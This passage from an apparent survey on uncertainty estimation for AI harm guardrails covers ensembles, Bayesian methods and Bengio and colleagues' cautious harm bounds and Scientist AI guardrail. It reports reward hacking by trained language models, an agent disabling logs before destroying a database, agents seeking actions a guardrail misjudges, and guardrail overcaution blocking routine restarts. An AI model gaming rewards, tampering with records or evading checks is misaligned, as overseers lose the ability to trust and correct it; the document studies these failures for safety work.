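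*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a part due to the random choice of training data and a part due to randomness in training. Deep ensembles capture only the second part, but this appears to be the larger one in the paper's experiments. Neither part includes errors that would persist in every rerun of the whole procedure, such as those caused by annotators who consistently mislabel a coded slur.

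### Reward models with different seeds

Reward models provide a closer test for harm predictors. A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, which makes the responses less like the reward model's training data. The language model can then get high scores for bad responses, a failure known as reward hacking.

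Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent this. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, with a different seed each time. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, all with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time.

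The researchers combined five reward models at a time and used each ensemble to select summaries of online posts. A larger reward model then compared the selected summaries with those from the language model without selection:

| Reward used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

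The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences, so it may share some errors with the ensembles. In evaluations by a separate language model that had not seen those preferences, ensembles with different pretraining seeds also did better on this task. On a dialogue task, these evaluations showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble when they selected among 32 responses, though both beat single reward models.

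Guard developers cannot easily get the gain from different pretraining seeds, because pretraining is expensive and they usually fine-tune an existing model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that ensembles steadily lose diversity as their members share a larger fraction of their training before branching. Disagreement also shrinks as models grow, but more slowly than the error from their limited capacity. The paper therefore predicts that ensembles of larger models will capture a larger share of epistemic uncertainty, although disagreement cannot reveal the capacity error.

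Some failures persisted even when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to maximise the ensembles' scores, summaries became twice as long, and summaries from models trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. The share of dialogue answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so averaging the scores did not prevent them.

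The error with longer summaries began in the training data, where people had preferred slightly longer ones. Every reward model extended this preference to lengths far beyond those it had trained on. A new seed cannot remove a misleading pattern from the data. The lists have no such obvious source in the preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but training moves the responses into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

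Combining models from different developers did not prevent the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics. Its reward was the probability that an evaluator answered "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way.

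Outside information worked better. In the version with one evaluator, including the true answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts kept accuracy stable, and including it in 1% allowed only a slight decline. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof, which requires something beyond the evaluators' own scores. Mathematics is an easy case, though, because a program can check the answers, and the true answers covered the same kind of problem throughout. For a new kind of harm, the developer may have no correct labels.

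Ensembles still help modestly when their members share errors. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. The ensemble picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average on this measure. In a separate test, four reward models had an effective size of about 1.5 independent models. That figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against a single imperfect reference.

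### Forcing members to differ

If random seeds don't produce enough variety, a developer can add a term to the training loss that rewards members for giving different predictions. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested four such methods on about 600 ensembles of image classifiers in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). The methods improved ensembles of small networks and harmed ensembles of large ones. Large networks are already confident and correct on most images, so on those images the members can differ only if some of them get worse. Combining different architectures avoided this harm, but the gains were small compared with those from using stronger networks.

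That study measured prediction quality, not the detection of novel inputs. A developer might accept slightly worse predictions in return for a reliable warning. To provide one, the ensemble's members would have to agree on familiar inputs and differ on novel ones, so the reward for differing should apply only to inputs outside the training data. The developer could apply it to unlabelled conversations from other sources, but would then have to guess what novel inputs will look like, as with outlier exposure.

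The members would also have to differ in a relevant way. One member could satisfy the training objective by treating conversations about shopping as dangerous, but that disagreement wouldn't help catch the lie about the failed tool call. At least one member has to learn a rule that gives the right answer on the new kind of harm, such as "false reports are unsafe", even though the training data give no reason to prefer it. Thousands of rules may fit the data, and five members can represent only a few of them.

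By the formula for effective size, five members are equivalent to four independent ones only if the correlation between their errors is at most 0.0625. That is well below the 0.8 in the earlier example and the 0.39 among Kohli's nine models. A developer can estimate this correlation only on labelled inputs, such as examples of a known kind of failure that were left out of training.

All members of an ensemble can fail together even if the correlation between every pair is zero. Suppose three guards each miss half of all harmful messages, and the misses of any two guards are uncorrelated. All three might miss the same quarter of the messages, while exactly one guard misses each of the rest. Or two guards might miss each of three quarters of the messages and none miss the remaining quarter, so that all three never miss the same message. A developer who tests an ensemble on a left-out kind of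 failure should therefore also count directly how often every member misses the same harmful input.

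## Bayesian estimates of epistemic uncertainty in neural networks

A Bayesian neural network would in principle use every possible setting of its weights, each in proportion to its plausibility, whereas an ensemble uses only a few.

### A posterior over weights

The developer starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that states how plausible each setting $w$ of the weights is before training. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that this setting gives to the training labels. The result is the posterior, and the network's prediction is an average over it:

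$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(w)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\qquad p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

An input has high epistemic uncertainty if plausible settings of the network's weights give different harm estimates for it. Mutual information measures this uncertainty, as it does for an ensemble. Nobody can compute the posterior over the weights exactly for a network of practical size, so all the methods in use approximate it.

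### A case with an exact answer

Linear regression is simple enough for an exact posterior. Suppose an action predictor estimates the damage $y$ that a job causes from its size $x$. The model is $y=w^\top\phi(x)$ plus noise, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features that the developer chooses. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. This prior is conjugate, which means that the posterior has the same form, here another Gaussian. Its covariance $S$ and the epistemic variance $v(x)$ of a prediction are

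$$S=\Big(I+\sum_i\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top\Big)^{-1}\qquad v(x)=\phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x)$$

The training data contain ten jobs, five of size −1 and five of size 1 on some standardised scale. With the features 1 and $x$, the sum is $10I$, so $S=I/11$ and $v(x)=(1+x^2)/11$. The variance is 0.18 for a familiar job of size 1 and 9.18 for a novel job of size 10. Other features give very different results with the same ten jobs:

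| Features | Variance at $x=1$ | Variance at $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and $x$ | 0.18 | 9.18 |
| 1 and the sign of $x$ | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Two bumps, $e^{-2(x+1)^2}$ and $e^{-2(x-1)^2}$ | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Infinitely many bumps, spread evenly along the line | 0.17 | 1.00 |

With two bumps, the model is more certain about the novel job than about the familiar ones, because both features are almost zero there, so no setting of the weights can change the prediction. The prior also matters. In the first row, lowering the prior variance of the slope from 1 to 0.01 reduces the variance at $x=10$ from 9.18 to 1.00. The formula for $v(x)$ doesn't include the labels, so the growth in the first row comes entirely from the features, the prior, the noise level and the positions of the training inputs.

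The last row is a Gaussian process, a model that places a prior directly on functions. Its kernel, the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$, is $e^{-2(x-x')^2}$ here. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that with such a kernel, the uncertainty starts out the same everywhere and training reduces it only near the training inputs, so the remaining uncertainty behaves roughly like an inverted density estimate.

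Infinitely wide neural networks are also Gaussian processes under suitable priors, so D'Angelo and Henning could study them without approximating the posterior. For ReLU networks, the kernel did not behave like a measure of distance, and the uncertainty did not follow the density of the training data. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly when the researchers sampled their posteriors with an accurate but computationally demanding method. Crude approximations therefore do not fully explain the mismatch between uncertainty and data density, although most of these experiments used simple, low-dimensional data.

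### Four cheaper methods

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, running each input through the network several times and using the spread of the outputs to approximate the spread of the posterior. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), Fellaji and Pennerath got the same results with 10 passes as with 30. The developer trains and stores only one network, but each check with ten passes takes about ten times as much computation as a single pass. All the passes use parts of the same trained network, so they may miss a different rule that a separate training run would have found.

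The last-layer Laplace approximation needs neither repeated passes nor retraining. It keeps all earlier layers fixed and places a Gaussian around the trained weights $\mu$ of the last layer. The Gaussian's covariance $\Sigma$ comes from the curvature of the training loss and the prior, and it is wide in directions where changing the weights barely worsens the fit. For two labels, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use the approximation

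$$p(\text{harm}\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\qquad z=\frac{\mu^\top\phi(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)}}$$

The numerator is the ordinary logit, and the denominator shrinks it where the weights are uncertain. This doesn't change the logit's sign, so the predicted label stays the same. The ReLU network discussed earlier had a logit of 4 at $\alpha=10$ and 9 at $\alpha=20$ along a line leading away from the data, with confidences of 0.98 and 0.9999. If the variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ is $0.04\alpha^2$, the confidences become 0.92 and 0.97, and they level off at 0.98 as $\alpha$ grows instead of approaching 1. A covariance 25 times as large would lower this limit to 0.69.

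Kristiadi and colleagues prove that such a limit exists for ReLU networks that choose between two labels. A developer can lower the limit by assuming a larger prior variance, but this also reduces confidence on familiar inputs. The method adds only a covariance matrix and one short calculation per input. However, it does not account for uncertainty about the features, so it does not help with feature collapse.

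An evidential network estimates the spread in a single pass. It outputs a distribution over harm probabilities, such as a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The mean of this distribution is $a/(a+b)$, and for a given mean, a larger sum $a+b$ makes it narrower. Beta(50, 50) and Beta(1, 1) both have a mean of 0.5, but the first is narrow and would suit the familiar server restart, while the second is wide and would suit the command from an unfamiliar tool.

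The training labels don't reveal how wide an evidential network's predicted distribution should be, because each label records only whether harm occurred. If the loss scores the distribution's mean, all distributions with the same mean score equally well. If the loss averages the score over the distribution, the narrowest of these scores best. The width therefore depends on a penalty term that the developer adds. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that the epistemic uncertainty of such networks does not vanish even with infinite data, although it should. Evidential networks can still do well on novelty benchmarks because, as *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) explains, these tests require only that the network rank inputs correctly by uncertainty,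 not that the uncertainty values be right.

A developer can also train a second model to predict the first one's error. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) describes a version called Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction. The second model learns from errors on examples outside the first model's training set and estimates how much of the expected loss a perfect predictor would avoid. For the cloud-tool actions with a harm estimate of 0.1 and a true rate of 0.6, the expected squared error is 0.49. A perfect predictor would still have an expected squared error of 0.24, so the avoidable part is 0.25.

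This method can detect an error that all members of an ensemble share, which measuring their disagreement cannot. It requires training a second model on labelled errors. If those errors include no cloud-tool actions, the second model must extrapolate to such actions, as the first did.

### Uncertainty that shrinks as networks grow

Fellaji and Pennerath found lower epistemic uncertainty in larger networks, the opposite of what theory predicts. A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, so its uncertainty should be higher, especially with little data. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and single networks with Monte Carlo dropout, at many sizes and with varying amounts of data. On handwritten digits, uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was low for large networks trained on few images, where theory predicts a peak. They call this the "epistemic uncertainty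 hole".

In that region, the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers fell below 0.5, so the networks tended to be less uncertain about house numbers than about familiar kinds of image. The same happened with small networks trained on plenty of data, and the hole does not explain that result. Large networks trained on plenty of data detected the house numbers well.

Andreas Kirsch showed in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that averages of many models barely disagree with each other. He suggests that a wide network may itself be such an average, because it sums the outputs of many units. If the harm estimates of independent small networks have a standard deviation of 0.2, averages of 100 of them have a standard deviation of only 0.02. If wide networks are such averages, they would agree with each other even when the parts within each one disagree a lot.

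To test this, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide digit classifier by selecting different subsets of its weights. Their mutual information was nearly as high as that of ten separately trained networks. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the selection procedure rewarded differences between the extracted networks. The extracted networks also detected novel images less well than the original network's entropy did.

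*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that arithmetic alone prevents a small ensemble from producing every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members have an average harm estimate of 0.01. Mutual information is largest when four members estimate 0 and one estimates 0.05, and it is then only 29% of the total uncertainty. With 50 members, the maximum is 75%. Larger networks are more confident, so more of their predictions are subject to this limit.

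In their experiments, networks with 4 to 41 million weights became less uncertain as they grew, and the epistemic share fell to about 20%, but the larger networks detected novel classes better. Kirsch also found that AUROC rose slightly with width on digits. The collapse therefore does not necessarily make the ranking of inputs worse, but a developer who moves to a larger guard cannot keep the old threshold on mutual information.

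The decline is gradual in language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* reports that disagreement between models of the same size falls by roughly 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in size. Disagreement could be several times higher on specialised text, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary text. In the larger models, disagreement was also a better indicator of avoidable prediction error than entropy. These results are encouraging, but they concern next-token prediction by models that were trained mostly separately. When two models shared the first half of their training, their disagreement fell by about 63%. It fell considerably more when they shared a larger part of their training and then trained only small add-on matrices, a way of fine-tuning a guard that takes little compute.

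The results are more worrying for graph neural networks, which process data about connected items. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensemble members kept agreeing under covariate shift even as their errors grew.

### Criticism of the aleatoric–epistemic split

Some researchers doubt that the two kinds of uncertainty are well defined. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) points out that adding a feature can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. For example, the outcome of the server restart looks random until the predictor also receives the number of connected users. The outcome may then be predictable, but the training data contain few restarts for each number of users.

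The usual estimates can also attribute an error to the wrong kind of uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on artificial data that included a region with almost no noise but a curve that was hard to learn. The members all missed the curve in the same way, so the ensemble reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there, although a better model would have removed the error. They also trained networks on 20 fresh samples of the data, with ten random starts each, to measure how much predictions really vary. All the methods they tested underestimated this variation. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for systematic error separately.

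Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. Mutual information, for instance, only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove. The estimate relies on the model's own predictions of those data and can be very inaccurate, but it is still useful for choosing which inputs to label next.

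They propose defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. With a loss of 4 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, this is the smaller of $4p$ (for passing the input) and $1-p$ (for flagging it), where $p$ is the probability of harm. It peaks at $p=0.2$, where both actions have the same expected loss, whereas entropy peaks at 0.5. This definition still uses the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't reveal a confident error either, and they insist on checking models against outside evidence.

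### The limit of unlimited familiar data

Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty might be the wrong signal for novelty. Li and colleagues consider the limit of infinite familiar data, where the posterior contracts around a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty vanishes for all inputs. Unfamiliar inputs still exist in that limit, so low epistemic uncertainty does not imply that an input is familiar.

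In the regression example, with $n$ training jobs split evenly between sizes −1 and 1, the epistemic variance at $x=10$ is $101/(n+1)$. It falls from 9.18 with ten jobs to 0.001 with 100,000, but it is always about 50 times the variance at $x=1$, so it would still rank the novel job above the familiar ones. This signal disappears when a score mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, which does not shrink as $n$ grows.

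Li and colleagues used such a mixed score in their experiment. They fitted a last layer on image features from a network trained on ImageNet to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation to the posterior over that layer's weights. Their novelty score was the maximum softmax probability after averaging over the posterior. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection worsened toward that of an ordinary network with a single setting of the weights. The experiment covers one small classifier with fixed features, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't establish how quickly other Bayesian methods would deteriorate.

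A Bayesian can reply that the posterior contracts to a single rule only if the rival rules make different predictions on the familiar data. If all the training jobs have size 1, the data determine only the sum of the intercept and the slope. As $n$ grows, the variance at $x=1$ falls to zero, while the variance at $x=10$ never drops below 40.5.

The guard that saw only successful tool calls is in the same position. If the rule "tool calls are safe" has a prior probability of 0.9 and the rule "truthful reports of tool calls are safe" has 0.1, these probabilities are unchanged after a million training conversations, because both rules predict the training labels equally well. If the first rule estimates the harm of the lie about the failed call at 0.01 and the second at 0.99, the weighted average is 0.11 and the mutual information is 0.29 nats. Both values stay the same however much familiar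 data the developer adds.

The reply works only if the model class contains the rival rules and the prior gives them reasonable probability. D'Angelo and Henning describe a class with two rules that differ on every input. A little data is enough to identify the right one, and uncertainty then disappears for familiar and novel inputs alike. A richer class avoids this but can make predictions worse. In one of their examples, the data followed a repeating pattern. A prior that allowed only repeating functions had about half the average test error of a more flexible prior, but its uncertainty no longer showed where the training data ended.

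For the lie, the 0.1 comes entirely from the prior, and no amount of familiar data can correct it. The average estimate of 0.11 would also pass a threshold of 0.2, so the system needs either a separate limit on disagreement or a rule based on the most pessimistic explanation that is still plausible.

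## Bounding harm by the most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a rule. The system keeps a posterior over theories of the world and rejects an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory. If a weight of 0.1 counts as plausible, the system would reject the lie about the failed tool call, because the probability of harm is 0.99 under the theory with that weight.

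They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote can overrule that member, but the highest harm estimate on the committee is never below the correct one. Because some theories fit the data much better than others, the rule ignores those that have become too implausible. Here are three theories' estimates for one action:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm estimate | Weight × estimate |
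|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 |

The average estimate is the sum of the last column, about 0.017. The cautious estimate depends on which theories are still plausible under the rule.

### Independent data

The simpler version of the bound assumes that observations are independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d. data). The system picks the theory whose weight multiplied by its harm estimate is largest, here theory C, and uses that theory's harm estimate of 0.60.

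Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite number of observations $N$, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. With enough independent data, the true theory gets the largest weight, so any other theory with a product at least as large must have a higher harm estimate.

The theorem doesn't specify how large $N$ is. Suppose the true theory gives the cloud-tool actions from the earlier example a 0.6 probability of harm, and a rival gives them 0.1. The theories agree on everything else, cloud-tool actions make up 0.1% of the data, and the rival starts out 1,000 times more plausible. The rule selects the true theory once its odds reach 1 to 6, which takes about 6,800 observations on average, including about seven cloud-tool actions. Until then, the bound is 0.1, which is below the true probability of harm. If the data contain no cloud-tool actions, the odds never change.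 The theorem excludes this case by assuming that any two theories predict different distributions of observations.

### Data that change over time

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues define a plausible set with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Sort the theories by posterior weight, so that $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots$, and keep those whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total:

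$$\mathcal I^\alpha=\{\,n: w_n\ge\alpha\,(w_1+\dots+w_n)\,\}$$

The cautious bound is the highest harm estimate in this set. Theory B has 0.08 of a running total of 0.98, or 8.2%, and theory C has 2%. So at $\alpha=0.05$, the set contains A and B, and the bound is 0.05. At $\alpha=0.01$, it also contains C, and the bound rises to 0.60. At $\alpha=0.1$, only A remains, and the bound falls to 0.001, which is lower than the plain average.

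The guarantee requires a small $\alpha$. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior weight and $\delta$ an acceptable probability of failure. If $\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{n\in\mathcal I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau_n)$$

at every time step and for every action and context $x$. The data may shift over time, because each theory describes the whole sequence of observations, including any shifts.

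The proof shows that the true theory's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. Let $W$ be 1 divided by this weight. With each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies $W$ by the observation's probability under the weighted average of the theories, divided by its probability under the true theory. If the true theory generates the observations, this ratio averages at most 1, because the true probabilities cancel and the remaining ones sum to at most 1. $W$ is therefore never expected to rise, which makes it a supermartingale.

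For example, suppose the true theory has weight 0.2, so $W=5$, and gives the next job a 0.5 probability of causing damage. A rival theory with weight 0.8 gives a probability of 0.9. If damage occurs, the true theory's weight falls to 0.12 and $W$ rises to 8.2. If not, the weight rises to 0.56 and $W$ falls to 1.8. Under the true theory the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average of $W$ is still 5.

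A gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning \$1 into \$20. By the same reasoning, known as Ville's inequality, the probability that $W$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. The weight of the true theory therefore stays above $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which keeps the theory in the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues also construct cases where the weight falls almost to this level with probability $\delta$, so the bound cannot be improved much in general.

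### The cost of a tiny prior

Nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory, and it may be extremely small. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2025 plan for a Scientist AI, use a prior that halves with every additional bit needed to write a theory down. A theory of 100 bits, the length of about twelve characters of text, would then have a prior weight of about $10^{-30}$. The table shows the $\alpha$ needed for a 95% guarantee, and how many theories the plausible set could contain if the leading theory has a weight of 0.9:

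| Prior weight of the true theory | $\alpha$ must be below | Maximum size of the plausible set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 21 |
| 1/1,024 | 0.00005 | about 2,000 |
| $2^{-100}$ | $4\times10^{-32}$ | about $2.5\times10^{30}$ |

A set this large will probably contain theories that predict harm from almost anything. For example, one theory might match the leading theory except that it predicts the next restart of a particular server will destroy all the company's data. If this exception takes 20 more bits to write down, the new theory has about a millionth of the original's weight. It fits all past data equally well, so more data of the same kind will not lower its relative weight. If $\alpha$ is well below a millionth, the new theory stays in the set and the system refuses the restart.

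Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) develop the idea for an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, a novel plan therefore risks a large loss for little gain. A mentor chooses the action whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. The mentor also takes over at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

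Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that if an unprecedented event has a simple enough description, a mentor will cause it before the agent's own planning does. The agent is therefore safe in this sense only if its mentors are. Both proofs assume the true environment has positive prior weight.

### The exploding bandit

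Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a small artificial bandit problem. In each episode, which lasted at most 25 steps, an agent chose repeatedly among ten arms, each described by ten known binary features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that also appeared in a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and all had the same prior weight. If a reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous.

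Before each step, a guardrail blocked every arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeded a threshold. The researchers compared four ways of making this estimate, over 10,000 episodes:

| Guardrail's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory (impossible in practice) | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds |
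| Plausible set | Blocked almost everything at low $\alpha$ and very little when $\alpha$ was near 1 |
| Bound for independent data | About as cautious as the plausible set at low $\alpha$ |

The explosions under the true theory result from the threshold. If every step carries the permitted 10% risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 steps is 93%.

At middling values of $\alpha$, the plausible set performed much like the posterior average. It sometimes gave lower rewards and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse. This is disappointing, because the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The true theory was always among the candidates, its prior weight was known, and the class was small enough to compute the posterior exactly.

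A separate test measured how often the cautious bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. With a prior weight of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. At larger values, the bound still held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate. A developer who checked only how often the bound held overall could miss its failures on the most dangerous actions.

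### When no theory in the class is right

All these guarantees assume that the true theory is one of the candidates and has positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a fair coin and two theories biased in opposite directions to show what can happen when this assumption fails.

Suppose a kind of job causes damage half the time, but the only two candidate theories give rates of 0.1 and 0.9. Each damaging job multiplies the odds in favour of the pessimistic theory by 9, and each harmless one divides them by 9. The odds therefore follow a random walk that never settles. Whenever there have been three more harmless jobs than damaging ones, the optimistic theory is favoured by 729 to 1. At $\alpha=0.01$, it is then the only plausible theory, so the bound is 0.1 although the true rate is 0.5. A smaller $\alpha$ only delays this failure, because the random walk eventually produces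 a lead of any size.

With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But closeness means how well a theory predicts the kind of data already observed, so the closest theory may be badly wrong about a rare or new kind of action. If all the theories in the class wrongly treat the new action as harmless, the highest harm estimate is also too low, just as an ensemble fails when its members share an error.

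*CIVeX* (2026) describes a verifier for agents' actions, such as database operations and service restarts, that has the same weakness. It considers several possible cause-and-effect diagrams and permits an action only if it passes under all of them. This limits the probability that the verifier permits a harmful action, provided the true diagram is among the candidates. That probability is measured over all proposed actions, not just the permitted ones, so if the limit is 5% and the verifier permits 10% of proposals, up to half of the permitted actions could be harmful.

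A developer can make the class more likely to contain the truth by making it enormous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, and argues that every known scientific model could be expressed this way. A class this rich may well contain the truth, but the true theory could be long and have a tiny prior weight, and the $\alpha$ in the earlier bound would have to be even smaller than that weight.

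### Finding the pessimistic theory

Even if the class contains the right theory, the system still has to find it. Networks can approximate a posterior with a feasible amount of computation, but they may miss whole groups of theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure that an unvisited place isn't a peak. If the search misses the one theory that correctly predicts harm, the cautious bound is too low. Bengio and colleagues suggest including every theory that human scientists have already proposed. This should help with known hazards, but scientists may not yet have proposed a theory that covers a new one.

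Bengio and colleagues say that finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. The system must also search for a cautious theory each time it checks an action, and they suggest training a network to do this search quickly. The network can make mistakes, and an agent that proposes many actions may learn to find ones whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for such errors.

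### Defining and recording harm

The bounds treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leave its definition to the developer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two reasonable definitions that can disagree. Under the causal definition, a decision harms a person if it causes the harm. Under the counterfactual definition, it harms the person if they would otherwise have been better off. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files a minute before a scheduled job would have deleted them anyway. This is harm under the causal definition but not the counterfactual one, because the customer would have lost the files regardless. If a safety rule doesn't make clear which definition applies, the posterior can include both, and the cautious bound then uses the stricter one if it is plausible enough.

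A more serious problem is that data contain only records of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether the harm variable means that harm has occurred or that harm has been recorded. As long as the records are correct, both fit the data equally well, so the data never provide evidence for the right one over the other.

If the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose the two theories start with equal weight, and an agent destroys a database after switching off the log. The "occurred" theory assigns a probability of 0.01 to a record showing no harm, and the "recorded" theory assigns it 0.99. The first such incident reduces the weight of the "occurred" theory from 0.5 to 0.01, and the second reduces it to 0.0001. At $\alpha=0.001$, the only theory that tracks actual harm then falls outside the plausible set.

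The cautious bound offers some protection before this happens. If $\alpha$ is small enough and the records have been correct so far, both theories are very likely to be in the plausible set. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the "occurred" theory, the system can reject the first attempt. This works only if the attempt is classified as tampering under that theory, and the protection may disappear after one successful attempt.

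### The Scientist AI guardrail

The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues concerns a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate direct observations from records that somebody made a claim. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior $P_n$ given $n$ such records. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance.

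A guardrail checks each answer before release. It asks the predictor $Q$ for the probability of a designated harmful event $H$ if the software releases the answer, and for the probability if it does not. With $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and a context $c$, the software withholds the answer and returns "noprediction" when

$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{withhold})\;\ge\;g$$

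where $g$ is a threshold set by the designers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause a designated harm. The software therefore returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the difference in log-odds would be 3.7.

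The guardrail is less pessimistic than the 2024 rule because the predictor approximates an average over theories. For example, if the three theories in the first table describe the release of an answer, and the probability of harm without releasing it is 0.001, the average probability of 0.017 gives a log-odds difference of 2.8, while theory C alone gives 7.3. With a threshold of 3, the software would release the answer even though theory C, which has 2% of the weight, gives a 60% chance of harm.

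Using log-odds also makes the guardrail stricter about increases in small risks than in large ones. An increase in the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.001 is a log-odds difference of 2.3, while an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 is a difference of only 0.4. A threshold of 1 would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds over 100 times as much probability of harm. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is safer, so an agent needs a safe default action for when the guardrail intervenes.

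### Epistemic caution

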